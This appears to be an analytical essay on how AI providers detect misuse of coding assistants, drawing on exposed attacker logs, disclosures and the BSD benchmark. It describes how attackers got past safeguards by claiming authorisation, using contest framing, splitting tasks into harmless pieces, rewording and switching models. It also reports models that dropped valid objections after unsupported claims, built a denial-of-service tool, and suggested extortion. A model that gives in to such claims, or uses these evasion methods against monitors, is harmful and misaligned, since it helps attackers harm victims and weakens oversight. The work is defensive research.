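OpenAI gave a clearer timeline in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026. Distillation means training one model on another's output, in this case reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The case raised a similar problem of connecting many accounts, although it didn't involve malware.

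The campaign began at a low volume on July 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that followed an extraction pattern. Further investigation found related activity by more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI had fully disrupted the campaign by July 28.

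The operation lasted about four weeks, but OpenAI shut it down within four days of the start of the surge. The increase in volume may have exposed the campaign, though OpenAI may already have been watching it. Once investigators had a pattern to search for, the number of known users nearly quadrupled. Coding requests that are split into parts may lack such a pattern.

In October, OpenAI disclosed less about two influence operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that the company didn't say how many accounts were involved. One operation used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under fake journalists' names. OpenAI identified nearly 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026, so the operators may have used ChatGPT for more than a year.

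### Tips as a test of recall

Anthropic says its leads come from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Outside tips can reveal accounts that its own detectors missed.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one such case. North Korean workers were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, earning money for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through information from partners. About 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and another 26% was general programming. A reviewer could have read most of those requests and found nothing wrong, because the offence lay in who was doing the work.

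A provider could use tips to estimate its recall. Suppose partners report 40 misusing accounts, and the provider's detectors had already flagged 30 of them. If those 40 were typical of all misusing accounts, recall would be about 75%. The estimate would probably be too high, because careless attackers are easier for both partners and detectors to find. Even so, outsiders would learn more from it than from a list of successful bans.

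Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the accounts reported to it by outsiders had already been flagged by its own systems. Prompt logs that attackers accidentally leave exposed are another check, since they can include sessions that no provider chose to disclose.

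## Prompt logs that attackers left behind

Coding assistants save a record of their sessions on the computer where they run. If an attacker leaves that computer open to the internet, researchers can read what he asked for and how the model answered.

On August 4, 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs and configuration files from machines where attackers had misused Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake.

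Cisco Talos calls the collection a "significant corpus" but doesn't give the number of logs or users. It also rarely names the model involved. Readers therefore can't calculate how often models refused or compare one provider with another. The amount of evidence also varies greatly between cases:

| Case | Recovered material | How the model responded |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service tool | Prompts, but not some of the files they mention | Objected after building the basic tool |
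| Bulk email | Five sessions | Objected, then reversed its assessment |
| Access to live camera streams | Two very long sessions | No refusal described |
| Testing of Brazilian websites | 64 sessions | Refused some attacks, helped with others |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | Configuration files and conversations | Refused, so the attacker changed models |
| Hephaestus, an automated intrusion toolkit | Agent instructions and other files | Little or no sign of refusal |
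| Theft of passwords and keys from web servers | Instruction files, code and output, but no conversation | Unknown |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Conversations with no direct link to the mining tools | Unknown |

### What got past the safeguards

The attackers did not need elaborate jailbreaks. One of their most common methods was to claim to own the target, and the models often accepted this without proof. Other attackers described their work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, or as a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants break into practice systems.

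One user repeatedly described his work as a contest while the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two sessions. His targets included live surveillance cameras. The model could not check whether he had entered a contest, but a reviewer could have noticed that the addresses it contacted belonged to working commercial services.

Some users wrote their claims into a memory or instruction file that applied to every later session. In one such file, a fraud operator declared all targets approved in advance. Honest researchers use these files too. Cisco Talos found one for a real bug bounty that listed the permitted and excluded systems and the payment for each type of flaw. A reviewer can check such a list against the company's published or private rules, but can't check a blanket claim of permission that way.

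Attackers also split risky work across several sessions and files. The Hephaestus toolkit divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and described their tasks in neutral words. Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Cisco Talos attributes the lack of refusals to safeguards that judge each request separately. This is plausible, but the toolkit used both splitting and neutral wording, so it's unclear from this case how much each helped it avoid refusals.

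Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* presents task splitting as the study's main finding. The study lists it as one of several methods and doesn't report how often attackers used it.

Refusals did stop some work. Models often asked inexperienced bug hunters for proof of authorisation, and one model agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but not by changing it. In the Telegram case, however, the attacker switched to a model without the usual restrictions after being refused, and his agent then copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users. A provider that refuses a request may therefore stop seeing the attacker's activity just as he becomes more dangerous, and the refused requests may be its only evidence.

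The user who tested Brazilian websites got inconsistent answers. The model would not run one exploit against a live site without written authorisation, but in other conversations he only had to say that a site or server was his. One password attack tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. He acknowledged that one server didn't belong to his target, yet later sessions include password attacks on the same infrastructure. A reviewer would need to see both conversations to notice the contradiction. Even then the case is ambiguous, because some files suggest he was a legitimate consultant.

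Biasini told IT Brew, in *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, that he found it hard to see a way out of this problem. Providers use verified access as a partial remedy, but Axios reports that some of the attackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

### An objection that came too late

A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic until it stops working. Attackers often send the traffic from a botnet, a large group of hijacked devices. One user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to launch this kind of attack, supposedly to test protection he had built for his home network. The model asked about the targets, accepted his answer and wrote the tool.

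He then complained that his bots weren't connecting properly, mentioned Android TVs and asked the model to remove an authentication step. The model began to object, and kept objecting as he insisted the devices were his own virtual machines. By then he seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

The model had little evidence of misuse at the start, because people do test their own networks this way. The number and type of devices showed his intent, but he revealed these only after he had the code.

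A reviewer who read the whole session would probably have recognised the misuse, but only after the assistant had provided the basic tool. The same is true of a monitor that rereads a session whenever new information contradicts the user's original explanation.

The late objections had some effect because the user couldn't fix the program himself and had to persuade the model again each time he found a fault. A better programmer could have finished the work without the assistant.

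### A claim that reversed the model's assessment

In the bulk-email case, the operator said he was cleaning a mailing list, but the files already showed otherwise. His system sent real messages to old addresses and recorded which ones still accepted mail, so that he could use those addresses in later campaigns. The messages looked like account notices from Tubely, a social website he had run years before.

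When the operator asked whether this was legal, the model distinguished between cleaning a company's own list and writing to strangers. It called his plan "phishing-adjacent" because people on the lists, which included 20 million BigBasket shoppers, had never signed up for Tubely. He replied that the addresses belonged to Tubely users. The model accepted this and concluded that the notices were accurate and that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that names such as "bigbasket" were internal labels for batches of data, an explanation he hadn't offered.

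Elsewhere in the logs, the operator described the lists as separate audiences from other sources. The model could have checked his claim against his own descriptions of the data, without asking him for identification or a contract. Cisco Talos also found public posts from 2009 to 2011 in which people complained that Tubely had taken addresses from its users' email accounts and sent invitations to their contacts.

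The reversal could also mislead a later reviewer. If a model summarises the session from its conclusion, the summary may describe a company contacting its own former users. A useful summary would include the original objection, the claim that ended it and the names of the lists.

A provider could flag sessions in which a model objects and then complies after the user makes an unsupported claim. Many of those flags would be wrong, since honest users also have to correct mistaken objections. Reviewers would still know to check whether anything besides the user's word justified the model's switch to complying.

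### More than 1,000 sessions from one server

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* gives a fuller record of a single attacker, who had broken into someone's server and was running Claude Code and Codex on it. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder and gave it to OALABS, a security research group, which recovered more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of intrusions at at least 14 companies.

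The attacker presented his work as authorised security testing. There were nine recorded policy-violation blocks from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex. Even if each block occurred in a different session, they affected about 1% of all sessions. He usually got past a block by rewording the request.

This percentage is only a rough measure of the safeguards. The recovered folders contained earlier sessions by a software developer who had owned the Claude installation, and it isn't clear whether OALABS excluded those sessions from the total. A model can also decline in an ordinary reply, which the software may not record as a policy violation. Both models were at least one generation old when OALABS published its findings.

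Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. An authorised tester has little reason to ask this. He eventually got suggestions anyway, including extortion and selling access. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports one refusal that he did not get around. It concerned the digital accounts of an individual and their family, whom an authorised test of a company wouldn't normally target.

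The attacker triggered ten blocks, but OALABS also triggered several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs. A provider that ranked accounts for review only by the number of blocks could have placed these researchers close to the attacker.

The attacker's requests may not have appeared under his own name. He broke into the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied all of it, including Claude Code, to another machine. The logs indicate that both men used the same installation. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) explains that Claude Code's credential file can contain working access tokens, so the copy may have let the attacker use the developer's account. Anthropic would then have faced the same problem as with stolen API keys. The attacker also had archives of other stolen Claude installations, which might have let him continue if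 Anthropic closed that account.

Help Net Security describes blocked requests but no warning, suspension or ban. Anthropic may have missed the activity, or it may have flagged the account without yet acting on it.

### Enforcement that the logs don't record

A case investigated by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that local logs can be incomplete. An attacker's AI agent exposed his entire workspace by starting a file server in the wrong folder. He had done most of his AI-assisted hacking with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He had also given Codex access to folders where he developed exploits, but the workspace contained no Codex conversations. He had changed a setting to limit the storage of responses.

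Unit 42 couldn't confirm from these files that he had used Codex. But OpenAI had its own records, which the attacker's change to the settings on his own computer did not affect. OpenAI told the researchers that its safeguards had refused requests and that, after further attempts, its systems had flagged and disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This happened before Unit 42 shared its findings.

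This is a single case, and outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the link. It still shows why the logs are better evidence about refusals than about offline review. A log usually contains the model's answer, so a researcher can see whether the model helped, but it doesn't contain an offline monitor's score or the strikes against an account. A ban might appear as a failed login, but researchers might never see that record if the attacker then switched to another account or computer.

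Some recovered material is also too incomplete to answer the question of refusals. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an exposed server linked to more than 900 successful exploits. Because the investigators didn't have the prompts, they couldn't tell whether the attacker had tried to deceive Claude. The security company CloudSEK did find human-written prompts in another exposed folder, including a reusable false claim of authorisation.

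The exposed logs also come disproportionately from careless people. The attacker in the OALABS case asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name. Attackers who secure their servers and delete their histories are less likely to appear in these collections.

The logs may also make refusals look less effective than they are. A person who gives up after the first refusal leaves a short conversation and probably no stolen data, so researchers have less reason to notice him than someone who got the model's help for months and left behind tools, target lists and hundreds of sessions. Cisco Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection", which fits the cases it found, but those cases don't show how many would-be attackers gave up.

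Researchers could also use recovered files to test a provider's recall, as they could with outside tips. SpecterOps notes that coding assistants' credential files can contain account identifiers, so a research group could privately ask the provider which of those accounts it had already flagged.

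## One program requested whole and in twenty parts

Attackers in several recorded cases split their work into harmless-looking pieces, but the records don't show how much this lowered their risk of detection. A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the effect is and which changes to sampled review would counter it.

### How harmless answers add up

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows how permitted answers can combine into a forbidden one. It describes a harmful text *w* as a set of parts, e₁ to eₙ, put together according to a structure *S*, so that w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}). A filter checks each part without access to the other parts or the structure, so if every part is permissible, even a filter that makes no mistakes will let them all through. The paper's main example is ransomware whose functions a user requests in separate conversations.

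They call such requests "Mosaic Prompts" and credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea. In his fiction, several robots that are forbidden to harm humans each perform a seemingly innocent step, and together they poison someone.

To get a program in parts, a user has to know its structure and which parts to ask for. A model that can output single letters can in principle output any text, but a user who knows which letters to request already has the text. Splitting is therefore most useful to someone who could almost write the program himself. OpenAI's *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes such a user. The models refused his direct requests for malicious code, so he asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. Many of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows, and OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave him abilities he couldn't have got from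 public sources.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user might also get the structure from the model. Less skilled people could then split a program into parts, but one of their requests would describe the whole program, and a reviewer might recognise it.

They conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and supplement their filters with access controls and user monitoring. Sampled review is one way to monitor users.

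### The chance of detection

For sampled review to catch a harmful output, the system has to flag it (probability *f*), the provider has to select it from the flagged outputs (*s*), and the reviewer has to recognise the harm (*r*). The chance that all of this happens is f × s × r. The chance that review misses *n* independent outputs is (1 − fsr)ⁿ, so the chance that it catches at least one is:

1 − (1 − fsr)ⁿ

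The figures below are illustrative. The user requests the same program either whole or in twenty parts.

| | Whole program | Each of twenty parts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a flag (*f*) | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that the provider samples a flagged output (*s*) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the reviewer recognises the harm (*r*) | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of detection per output (*fsr*) | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| **Chance of detecting the program** | **8.1%** | **2.0%** |

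Splitting the program gives the provider twenty chances to detect it instead of one, but each chance is 81 times smaller, so detection falls to about a quarter of its former level. Splitting helps the user only if the chance per part falls faster than the number of parts rises. If each part kept its 0.1% chance, it would take 85 parts for detection to return to 8.1%. But dividing the program that finely would probably make each part look even more ordinary.

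Splitting a program into a very large number of requests can still make detection more likely. In a worst-case argument, Glukhov and colleagues show that a user could in theory recover a forbidden text one bit at a time. Recovering a 10,000-byte program this way would take 80,000 requests. Even if each request had a one in 100,000 chance of detection, the provider would have about a 55% chance of catching at least one.

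Splitting the program into twenty parts reduces detection almost entirely because reviewers usually don't realise what they are looking at. The system produces an average of one flag across the twenty parts (20 × 0.05), compared with 0.9 for the whole program. The chance that a reviewer opens at least one part is 9.5%, slightly higher than the 9.0% chance that a reviewer opens the whole program.

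The calculation leaves out real-time blocking. A classifier that flags the whole program 90% of the time might also stop the user from receiving it, while most of the parts would get through, so splitting may help the user more than the calculation shows. But a provider that detects the program partway through can withhold the rest. If detection happens at all, it is about equally likely at any of the twenty parts, so a provider that reviewed each part immediately would step in about halfway through on average, though offline review is often slower.

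### Sampling more or showing more

The provider could sample 20% of flagged outputs instead of 10%. Each part would then have a 0.2% chance of detection, and the chance of catching the program would rise from 2.0% to 3.9%.

It could instead keep the sampling rate at 10% and let the reviewer open the account's history. The reviewer could then see that the encryption function belongs with a script that deletes backups. If this raised the chance of recognition from 20% to 80%, detection would rise to 7.7%, almost as high as when the whole program is requested at once.

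Sampling four times as many flagged outputs would also give a 7.7% chance of catching the program, because only the product of *f*, *s* and *r* matters. But sampling reaches its limit sooner. A provider that reviewed every flagged part in isolation would still catch the program only 18% of the time, compared with 56% if reviewers also saw the history.

Judging parts on their own can also lead to false accusations, because a legitimate developer's encryption function may be identical to an attacker's. When the functions are identical, a reviewer who recognizes 20% of the attackers' functions as malicious will also wrongly accuse about 20% of the legitimate developers whose functions reach review. More sampling increases these mistakes along with the detections, whereas a user's history can contain evidence that distinguishes an attacker from a legitimate developer.

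But reading histories takes time. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 flagged outputs a day and spend two minutes on each, or about 33 hours. If they read the history behind each output and that takes 20 minutes, the total rises to 333 hours. Reviewing 4,000 single outputs would give the same 7.7% chance of detection in only 133 hours. In this example, reading histories saves time only if each one takes less than eight minutes.

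*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that keeps each user's most suspicious earlier prompts and gives them to a model along with the new one, so the model has less to read. This needs only one extra model call, but harmless requests mixed in with the attack increase false alarms.

Opening customers' histories also reduces their privacy. On average, 19 of the 20 parts are unflagged, so the provider has to store ordinary traffic as well as flagged outputs, or reviewers would have almost no history to open. A reviewer may then read weeks of unrelated work, and because misuse is rare, most of the customers whose histories reviewers open will be innocent. Sampling more outputs would affect many customers but expose much less of each one's work.

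### When the flags come together

The calculation so far applies when a flag on one part doesn't affect the chance of a flag on another. At the opposite extreme, the system flags all twenty parts 5% of the time and none of them the other 95%. The average is still one flag per program, but usually there is nothing to sample. When all twenty parts are flagged, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so the overall chance is 5% of that, or about 1.7%.

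| What the provider does | Flags independent | All parts flagged or none |
|---|---:|---:|
| Samples 10%, shows one part | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Samples 20%, shows one part | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Samples 10%, shows the history | 7.7% | 4.1% |

Correlation barely affects the original set-up but nearly halves the chance of detection when reviewers see the history. No amount of reviewing can raise detection above 5% in the right-hand column, because reviewers have nothing to open in the other 95% of cases. The 4.1% figure holds only if every reading gives a fresh chance of recognition. If a reviewer who misunderstands the history once would misunderstand it every time, the figure falls to 3.5%.

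Real flags probably fall between these extremes. One reason they may be correlated is that requests for parts of one program can share code. The operator in OpenAI's case returned to the same code in many conversations, so a classifier that recognised something in that code could have flagged many of those conversations. Requests can also share an instruction file that the assistant loads at the start of every session. If a provider monitors an account more strictly after a warning, all of that account's later requests are more likely to be flagged.

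If a classifier doesn't treat file-handling code as relevant to security, it may miss every part of a program that mainly handles files. Splitting the program into more parts then gives the provider hardly any new chances to catch it. Adding a second classifier that makes different mistakes would help more than running the first one again.

A provider that ranks accounts by risk instead of sampling flags at random would probably examine an account with twenty flags, because that many together stand out.

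### What each level of review still sees

Opening the history works only if the history contains the other parts. Whether it does depends on where the user has separated them.

| Parts spread over | Reviews that may see only some of the parts | Reviews that can still see all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of one session | Request-level | Session-level, account-level |
| Sessions of one account | Request-level, session-level | Account-level |
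| Accounts at one provider | Request-level, session-level, account-level | Review of linked accounts |
| Several providers | Any review by a single provider | Review that combines providers' records |

If each of the twenty parts comes from a different account, a reviewer who opens an account's history finds only the part they have already seen, so recognition falls back to 20% and detection to 2.0%.

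OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) reports that a Russian-speaking malware developer used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement to his code, then abandoned the account. Reviewing each account separately could not have built up a history of his requests. OpenAI still detected the activity, at what looked like an early stage, and banned the accounts.

OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't explain how it connected the accounts. Some of the requests, such as those for help with changing antivirus settings and with code that reported newly infected computers, may have been suspicious on their own. The case therefore shows that an attacker who abandons accounts can still be caught, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have found twenty parts that all looked harmless.

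### Linking accounts

A provider can try to reconstruct the history by finding accounts that belong to the same person. *Magnet* suggests linking them through details that are harder to vary from account to account than a user ID: payment methods, login tokens, internet addresses and device fingerprints (combinations of browser and hardware details that help identify a device). It doesn't test how well any of these works.

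Anthropic has used some of these links. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to one of them, DeepSeek, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the metadata sent with each request. Many of the prompts looked benign on their own, as the parts of a split program would.

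The campaigns were much easier to notice, though. They produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account, and variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. A program requested in twenty parts may produce only twenty exchanges, each about something different, so the provider would have to rely on payment and device details to link them.

Outside evidence can also provide a link. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of publicly reported hacking groups. According to OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025), at least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that was also reportedly used to send phishing messages. OpenAI could make that connection only because other organisations had reported the attacks.

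Brown and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker who uses many accounts has to keep setting up new ones, perhaps with a new payment method or proof of identity each time, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual. Providers could make accounts harder to set up by requiring stricter identity checks, but honest customers would have to pass them too.

Attackers have found ways to make using many accounts easier. Google's threat intelligence team has observed groups that automate registration, hide their device fingerprints and send traffic through relays that pool many accounts. The team recommends that providers look for these relays in their network data, which can show that accounts share a relay but not that they belong to the same person. One relay network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying campaign's traffic with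 requests from unrelated customers.

The payment details on a stolen account identify the victim, so a provider that links the account to others by its payment card may add the victim's colleagues to the investigation and leave out the attacker. Google also reports that demand for stolen AI accounts has risen sharply and that their average price has more than doubled this year, according to SecurityBrief, a technology news site.

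Links can also connect innocent people, since everyone in an office may share an internet address. Suppose a ransomware program needs four ordinary functions, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of asking for each one in any month. A single developer has a one in 10,000 chance of asking for all four that month. But if the provider treats 50 developers in the same office as one user, the group has about a 98% chance of doing so. A shared address is weak grounds for combining histories, so the provider needs more specific links, such as the same unusual file names or the same device.

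### Sharing between providers

A user can also send the parts to different companies' models. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it has increasingly banned attackers who appeared to be using several AI models. *Magnet* warns of a stronger version, in which a user sends each part to the model least likely to refuse it. Its experiments didn't test this, because each attack used models from a single family.

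If reviewers see only one part at a time, spreading the work over four providers with the same review system doesn't change the chance of detection, which is still 0.1% for each part and 2.0% in total. But opening the history becomes less useful, because each provider has only five of the parts. If seeing five parts gave the reviewer a 40% chance of recognising the program instead of 80%, the chance that at least one provider caught it would be 3.9% instead of 7.7%.

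The main arrangement for sharing is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a trial among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about threats to their models, dangerous capabilities, and weaknesses such as jailbreaks. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving systems that detect misuse.

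The agreement may not cover someone who obtains malware through ordinary requests. He hasn't broken into a model and may not have used a jailbreak, although a provider could regard splitting the request as a way around its safeguards. The forum chose a narrow scope so that companies would receive information they could act on. In February 2026, it reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Comparing customers' apparently harmless requests would be a much larger step, and would require each company to disclose the work of mostly innocent people.

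The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, or are unsure what the law allows. It had to design the system to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The trial leaves out many providers, including DeepSeek, and no provider can share records of a model that attackers run on their own computers.

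Sharing is more practical once one provider has recognised an attacker and can pass on indicators, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign and OpenAI did after banning the malware operator who had asked for building blocks. In the four-provider example, one provider would first have to recognise the program from its own five parts. The other three could then use its indicators to find the remaining fifteen in their stored records.

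Some companies can see traffic to several developers' models without any such agreement. *Magnet* attacked nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all through GitHub Copilot. If a user of such a service sends the parts to different developers' models, the service may have a record of every part, even though each developer has only some of them.

Companies outside the AI industry may also encounter the finished program. The developer in the OpenAI case disguised his malware as a tool for video games and distributed it through a public code repository, and some samples appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. OpenAI worked with the code host to remove the repository. Companies that encounter such a program could also send a sample to AI providers, which could search their stored outputs for matching code. The providers would then know what the finished program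 does before they looked for the parts.

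## A benchmark for detectors that remember earlier requests

The twenty-part example assumed that letting reviewers open a user's history raised their chance of recognising the program from 20% to 80%. Two research groups published experiments in June 2025 that bear on this assumption. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors that remember a user's earlier requests with detectors that don't. Its method for producing test questions is called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues studied monitors that reread a conversation after each new message. Newer models have replaced the ones both groups used, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

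### A strong model and a weak one

BSD assumes an attacker with moderate expertise and access to two models. The strong model is a commercial one that could do the harmful task but refuses to. The weak model runs on the attacker's own computer and has no safeguards, but it can't do the task alone. He asks the strong model for help that looks harmless, then uses the weak model to work out the final answer. He succeeds if he completes the task and the provider doesn't detect him.

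The provider of the strong model can track everything this user sends it across sessions. It can't observe the weak model, which does the openly harmful part of the work. It also has to keep the service useful to everyone else, which rules out stopping misuse by blocking all users.

Existing test sets didn't fit this situation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could solve more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, a common safety test, so an attacker wouldn't need a strong model for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so an attacker could ask them directly.

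### How 50 questions survived

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 make WMDP questions more harmful and more difficult. They kept a question only if several strong models without safety training agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to give it, and the weaker models Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

This left 50 biology questions. There were 4,800 candidates according to the paper's main text, but the three rounds in its appendix add up to 7,500, so at most about 1% survived. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions.

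Agreement among models doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because the models may share a mistake. However, the biology questions do seem to measure real ability. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on BSD as on general biology reasoning, with a correlation of 0.94. For WMDP's biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11.

### What the attacker gained

The misuse rate is the share of questions the attacker answers correctly. Misuse uplift is how much the strong model adds to what the attacker could do without it. Qwen2.5-7B on its own scored 28% to 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four choices.

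The table shows the misuse rate on the biology questions when the attacker could also send up to twelve requests per question to a strong model. Brown and colleagues tested four jailbreaks, an earlier splitting method, and their own improved version of it.

| Strong model | Best of four jailbreaks | Earlier splitting method | Improved splitting method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
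| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 60.4% | 64.0% |

Splitting clearly helped the attacker, but it didn't consistently beat jailbreaks. The improved method scored highest on only two of the six models. Brown and colleagues call splitting the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although one jailbreak scored 0.7 points higher in their results. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between the best jailbreak and the improved method are small enough to be due to chance.

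Strong models willingly answer the questions in WMDP, and on that benchmark splitting a question gave worse results than asking it directly. Splitting therefore seems to help on BSD by getting past refusals rather than by making the models better at solving problems.

The gain also depends on how much weaker the weak model is than the strong one. A revised version of the paper repeats the biology test with larger open models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% alone and no better with help from GPT-5, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with help from GPT-5. Llama's score alone was low partly because it refused some questions, so GPT-5 added less knowledge than the 37-point rise suggests. An attacker could train an open model not to refuse.

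The uplift on the cybersecurity questions was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them. The set has only 15 questions, so each one changes the score by nearly 7 points.

### Detectors with and without memory

To measure detectability, Brown and colleagues applied the same attacks to questions from BSD and WMDP. The detector had to distinguish the BSD prompts, which counted as harmful, from the WMDP prompts, which counted as harmless. This is hard because both sets concern dangerous subjects.

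They report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, one prompt at a time | Split requests, one prompt at a time | Users who split requests, with memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a small safety classifier | 0.71 | 0.60 | Not reported |
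| The same classifier, trained on examples of the attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | Not reported | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Training the classifier helped, but split requests remained harder to detect than jailbreaks. Memory helped the general model a lot but made little difference to the small classifier. The larger general model was worse than the classifier at judging single prompts but better at finding a pattern across several. A provider that adds memory to a detector may therefore need a more capable model to benefit from it.

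The detector's memory is a short list (a buffer) of the user's most suspicious prompts, which a model reads along with each new request. A classifier picks these prompts from all of the user's sessions by scoring each one for harmfulness. If the model flags the user for attempted misuse, the system refuses the user's later requests.

A simpler memory would keep the most recent prompts. Brown and colleagues assume that the detector can hold about 30, so a few weeks of ordinary work would push out an early suspicious prompt. Keeping the most suspicious prompts solves this, but only if the harmful parts score at least slightly higher than the user's other requests. If a developer often works on security, a request for an ordinary encryption function might never enter the buffer. *Magnet* doesn't depend on this difference in scores because it records capabilities instead of prompts.

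The buffer needs much less storage than full histories, and it keeps the text that a human reviewer would want to read first. However, it contains only prompts, so it would miss anything revealing that a coding agent might write in response to a vague instruction.

### The missing false-alarm rate

The column labelled "FPR" (false positive rate) in the paper's appendix gives the share of flags that are wrong, since the figure in every row is exactly 1 minus the precision. A false positive rate is normally the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. The paper does not report that rate separately, though a provider needs to know how many innocent users a detector would flag.

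At 90% recall, the detector with memory had a precision of 13% to 19%, depending on how much harmless activity surrounded the harmful prompts. The number of innocent users it flagged depends on how many of the tested users were attackers, which Brown and colleagues don't state.

Suppose a test includes 10,000 users and the detector has 90% recall and 17.4% precision. If 100 of the users are attackers, it flags 90 of them and about 427 innocent users (4.3% of the innocent users). If 1,000 are attackers, it flags 900 of them and about 4,270 innocent users (47%). The published precision would be the same in both cases, although a provider might consider using the first detector and the second would be useless.

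Memory appears to help most when harmful prompts are rare, but the precision figures that suggest this aren't directly comparable. When one prompt in 4,000 was harmful, precision fell to almost zero for the detector without memory and stayed at 17.4% for the buffer. However, the detector without memory was used to find harmful prompts, while the buffer was used to find the users who sent them. Mixing more harmless prompts in with each attacker's harmful ones makes harmful prompts rarer without necessarily making attackers rarer.

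That result is also hard to interpret because Brown and colleagues describe histories of 10 to 400 prompts. If one prompt in 4,000 is harmful, even a history of 400 has only about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one. Unless the experiment gave every attacker at least one harmful prompt, a detector with 90% recall would have to flag many attackers whose histories contained no evidence against them, and it would also flag most innocent users.

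The benchmark's innocent users were also not much like a coding assistant's customers. Their prompts came from WMDP, whereas programmers send error messages, tests and requests to rename variables. Most such messages should be easy to recognise as harmless, but someone would still have to measure the false-alarm rate on real coding traffic.

### From multiple choice to working code

Multiple-choice questions make scoring easy and objective, because no one has to build a weapon or ask a model to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. But the attacker in BSD only has to choose a letter, and the cybersecurity questions cover things like which tool or first step would suit an attack. The attacker can sometimes find the answer by ruling out the other three.

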